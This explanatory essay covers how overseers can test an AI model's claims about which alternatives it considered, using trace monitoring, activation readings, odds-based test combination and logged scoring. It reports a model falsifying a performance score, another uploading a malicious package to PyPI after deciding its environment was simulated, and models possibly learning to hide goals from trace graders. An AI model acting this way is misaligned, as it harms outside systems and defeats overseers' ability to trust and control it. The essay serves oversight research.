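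This is a real improvement, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating. The reward also doesn't fully test claims about which alternatives the model considered. A trace that ends "so I'll use a sorted list" makes a sorted list very likely in the answer, whether or not the earlier comparison with a hash map affected the choice. Anwar and colleagues found that their training made reasoning matter more to the final answer, but this can't verify a particular comparison.

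Developers have also put training pressure on traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that models that scored some of its training runs could see the traces. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed OpenAI's investigation before publication. Access to the traces had no measurable effect on the scores, and monitorability stayed about the same during training. The reviewer judged that these findings removed about 80% of the concern.

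The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a worrying goal in one trace in a thousand, and the grader marks down only those traces. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the overall monitorability score would hardly move. Redwood also had to take some of OpenAI's evidence on trust, because the amount of training involved is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of traces to the reward signal for Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

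Neither review examines claims about considered alternatives, but these claims seem particularly vulnerable to such pressure. Mentioning alternatives makes reasoning look careful, so a grader that sees traces may reward a model for mentioning options it never seriously weighed. Showing traces to users could have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues expect that it would give developers a reason to train traces to look safe, but they don't recommend for or against showing them. OpenAI finds current models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warns that this could change if models learn to disguise it when they detect monitoring.

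### Activation readings in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. OpenAI's recent cards include monitorability results. In its cards, Anthropic also reports using activations to look for things a model thinks but does not write. The contents list of the Mythos Preview card includes sections on unspoken awareness of tests and of graders. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions while its activations indicated that it knew they were transgressive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 again covers the model's internals.

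Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. Descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations, so the tool doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, may itself recognise an artificial task and describe a suspicion that the original model never had.

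These readings can help auditors, but not reliably. In one exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a real audit of Opus 4.6, in which the Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" while the model was falsifying a performance score. The reading supported an accusation that was already clear from the file edits.

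An exercise with Mythos 5 was a hard test of a model's stated reasons. Anthropic gave the model a fictional company to hack and incorrectly told it that it had no internet access. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Before the upload, its trace included the question of whether the repository was real and a statement that uploading to the real one would be an attack. The trace then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and the model continued.

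In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it regretted making such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. In the original trace, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

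The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but still acted outside its test environment about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. So if Mythos 5 had later written "I considered whether the target was real", its trace would have supported the claim, although the answer seems to have made little difference to what it did unless the evidence was explicit.

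The activations were less informative. Of 234 actions for which the trace called the environment simulated, 44 had activation descriptions suggesting that it was real. A second tool found uncertain words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic calls this weakly suggestive that the model had doubts it did not write down. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the environment contained many signs of the public internet, and a description could reflect those signs without reflecting what the model concluded from them.

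Anthropic tested new monitors that read traces for sabotage and reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's stated belief that the environment was simulated misled them. The model's answers to direct questions also varied with how researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when researchers described its reply as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

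### Combining the results of several tests

Someone with results from several tests can combine them using odds:

odds after a test = odds before × [*P*(pass | claim true) / *P*(pass | claim false)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consideration claim is as likely to be true as false, and that 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones pass a test. Passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80/40, or 2, and failing multiplies them by 20/60, or one third.

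| Result | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Passes the first test | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Passes, and a second test merely repeats the first | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Passes, and also passes an independent test of equal strength | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Fails the first test | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Two tests are independent in the relevant sense if passing one makes passing the other no more likely, both among true claims and among false ones. Two monitors that read the same trace are far from independent, because a persuasive false comparison can fool both. For example, a claim that passes the first monitor might have 2 to 1 odds of being true. If the second monitor passes 90% of the true claims that reach it and 80% of the false ones, passing it raises those odds only to 2.25 to 1, which is an increase in probability from 67% to 69%.

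The likelihood ratios from two tests should be multiplied only if both test the same part of the claim. If a model says it rejected a hash map because of the memory limit, changing the limit tests the stated reason, while a probe tests whether the model represented the hash map at all. Multiplying the two ratios would exaggerate the evidence for either part.

The biggest practical problem is that nobody knows the real pass rates, because researchers have no reliable collection of true and false claims about silent consideration. An overseer should therefore try several plausible pass rates and see whether the decision changes.

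### Recording the options before the choice

A system can avoid much of this uncertainty by making consideration an observable event. For the sensor readings, it might work as follows:

1. The model lists possible data structures, and ordinary software saves the list before anything else happens.
2. In separate requests, the model scores each option on fixed criteria, without seeing the other options' scores.
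3. The software saves the scores and picks the option with the highest total.
4. The model writes the code for that option, and the software builds the explanation from the saved record.

Here is an invented log, with scores out of 10:

| Option | Saves memory | Fast lookup | Keeps time order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list | 8 | 6 | 9 | 23 |
| Hash map | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Database | 3 | 7 | 9 | 19 |

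If nobody can alter the software's records later, this log proves that the system listed a hash map, scored it and gave it a lower total before choosing. The stated reason can also be checked exactly. With a perfect 10 for memory, the hash map would have totalled 21 and still lost. If it had matched the sorted list on time order, its total would have been 24, and it would have won. "I chose a sorted list because memory was tight" would therefore be a false account of this decision.

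The log doesn't show that the scores are right or how the model arrived at them. A model that already favours a sorted list may propose weak alternatives or give good ones low scores. Hiding the other scores makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, so a tester should also shuffle the options, rename them and repeat the scoring. The model may also have thought of a fourth option and left it off the list, which the log wouldn't show.

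The exact check works only because software makes the final choice by a fixed rule. If a model reads the scores and then chooses, the log shows only that the scores were available. A tester can swap the totals of the sorted list and the hash map and rerun that step. If the model still picks the sorted list, the scores may have had no effect on its choice.

Separate steps take more computation, and the model may choose differently than it would have in a single reply. A log from this procedure therefore doesn't show how the same model considers options without the procedure. These drawbacks are usually acceptable for a decision that someone may later have to explain.

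### Matching the checks to the stakes

A programmer who asks a model for a throwaway script can accept its claim "I considered a hash map" without checking, because little depends on whether it is true. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept relying on a model's judgement when the stakes are low, but consider its explanations insufficient on their own when it acts autonomously and the stakes are high. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. In medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

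Overseers often don't need to know whether a model really considered an alternative, because they can test the alternative themselves. Suppose an assistant writes sensor code and says it considered a hash map but rejected it because memory was limited. A programmer who has to maintain the code for years mostly needs to know whether a hash map would work better, and can find out by building both versions and measuring them. If the programmer also wants to know whether to trust the assistant's reasons next time, it is worthwhile to rerun the request with more memory available and see whether the assistant's choice changes.

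An unreliable check can still be useful when its mistakes do little harm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms may be good enough if the system can discard a suspicious action and have the model try again. A user deciding whether an agent may delete a customer database can't rely on a second attempt. The agent should have to list the alternatives before it chooses, and someone else should check that a backup exists. The agent's claim that it considered making a backup should be given almost no weight.

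Developers deciding whether to release a model need tests that fail in different ways, such as trace monitoring, reruns with edited evidence and activation readings. They also need safeguards that work even if all the model's stated reasons are false. Anthropic believes the Claude incidents would not have happened if the test environments had had no internet access, as Anthropic intended. That safeguard would have worked whatever Mythos 5 believed about the simulation.
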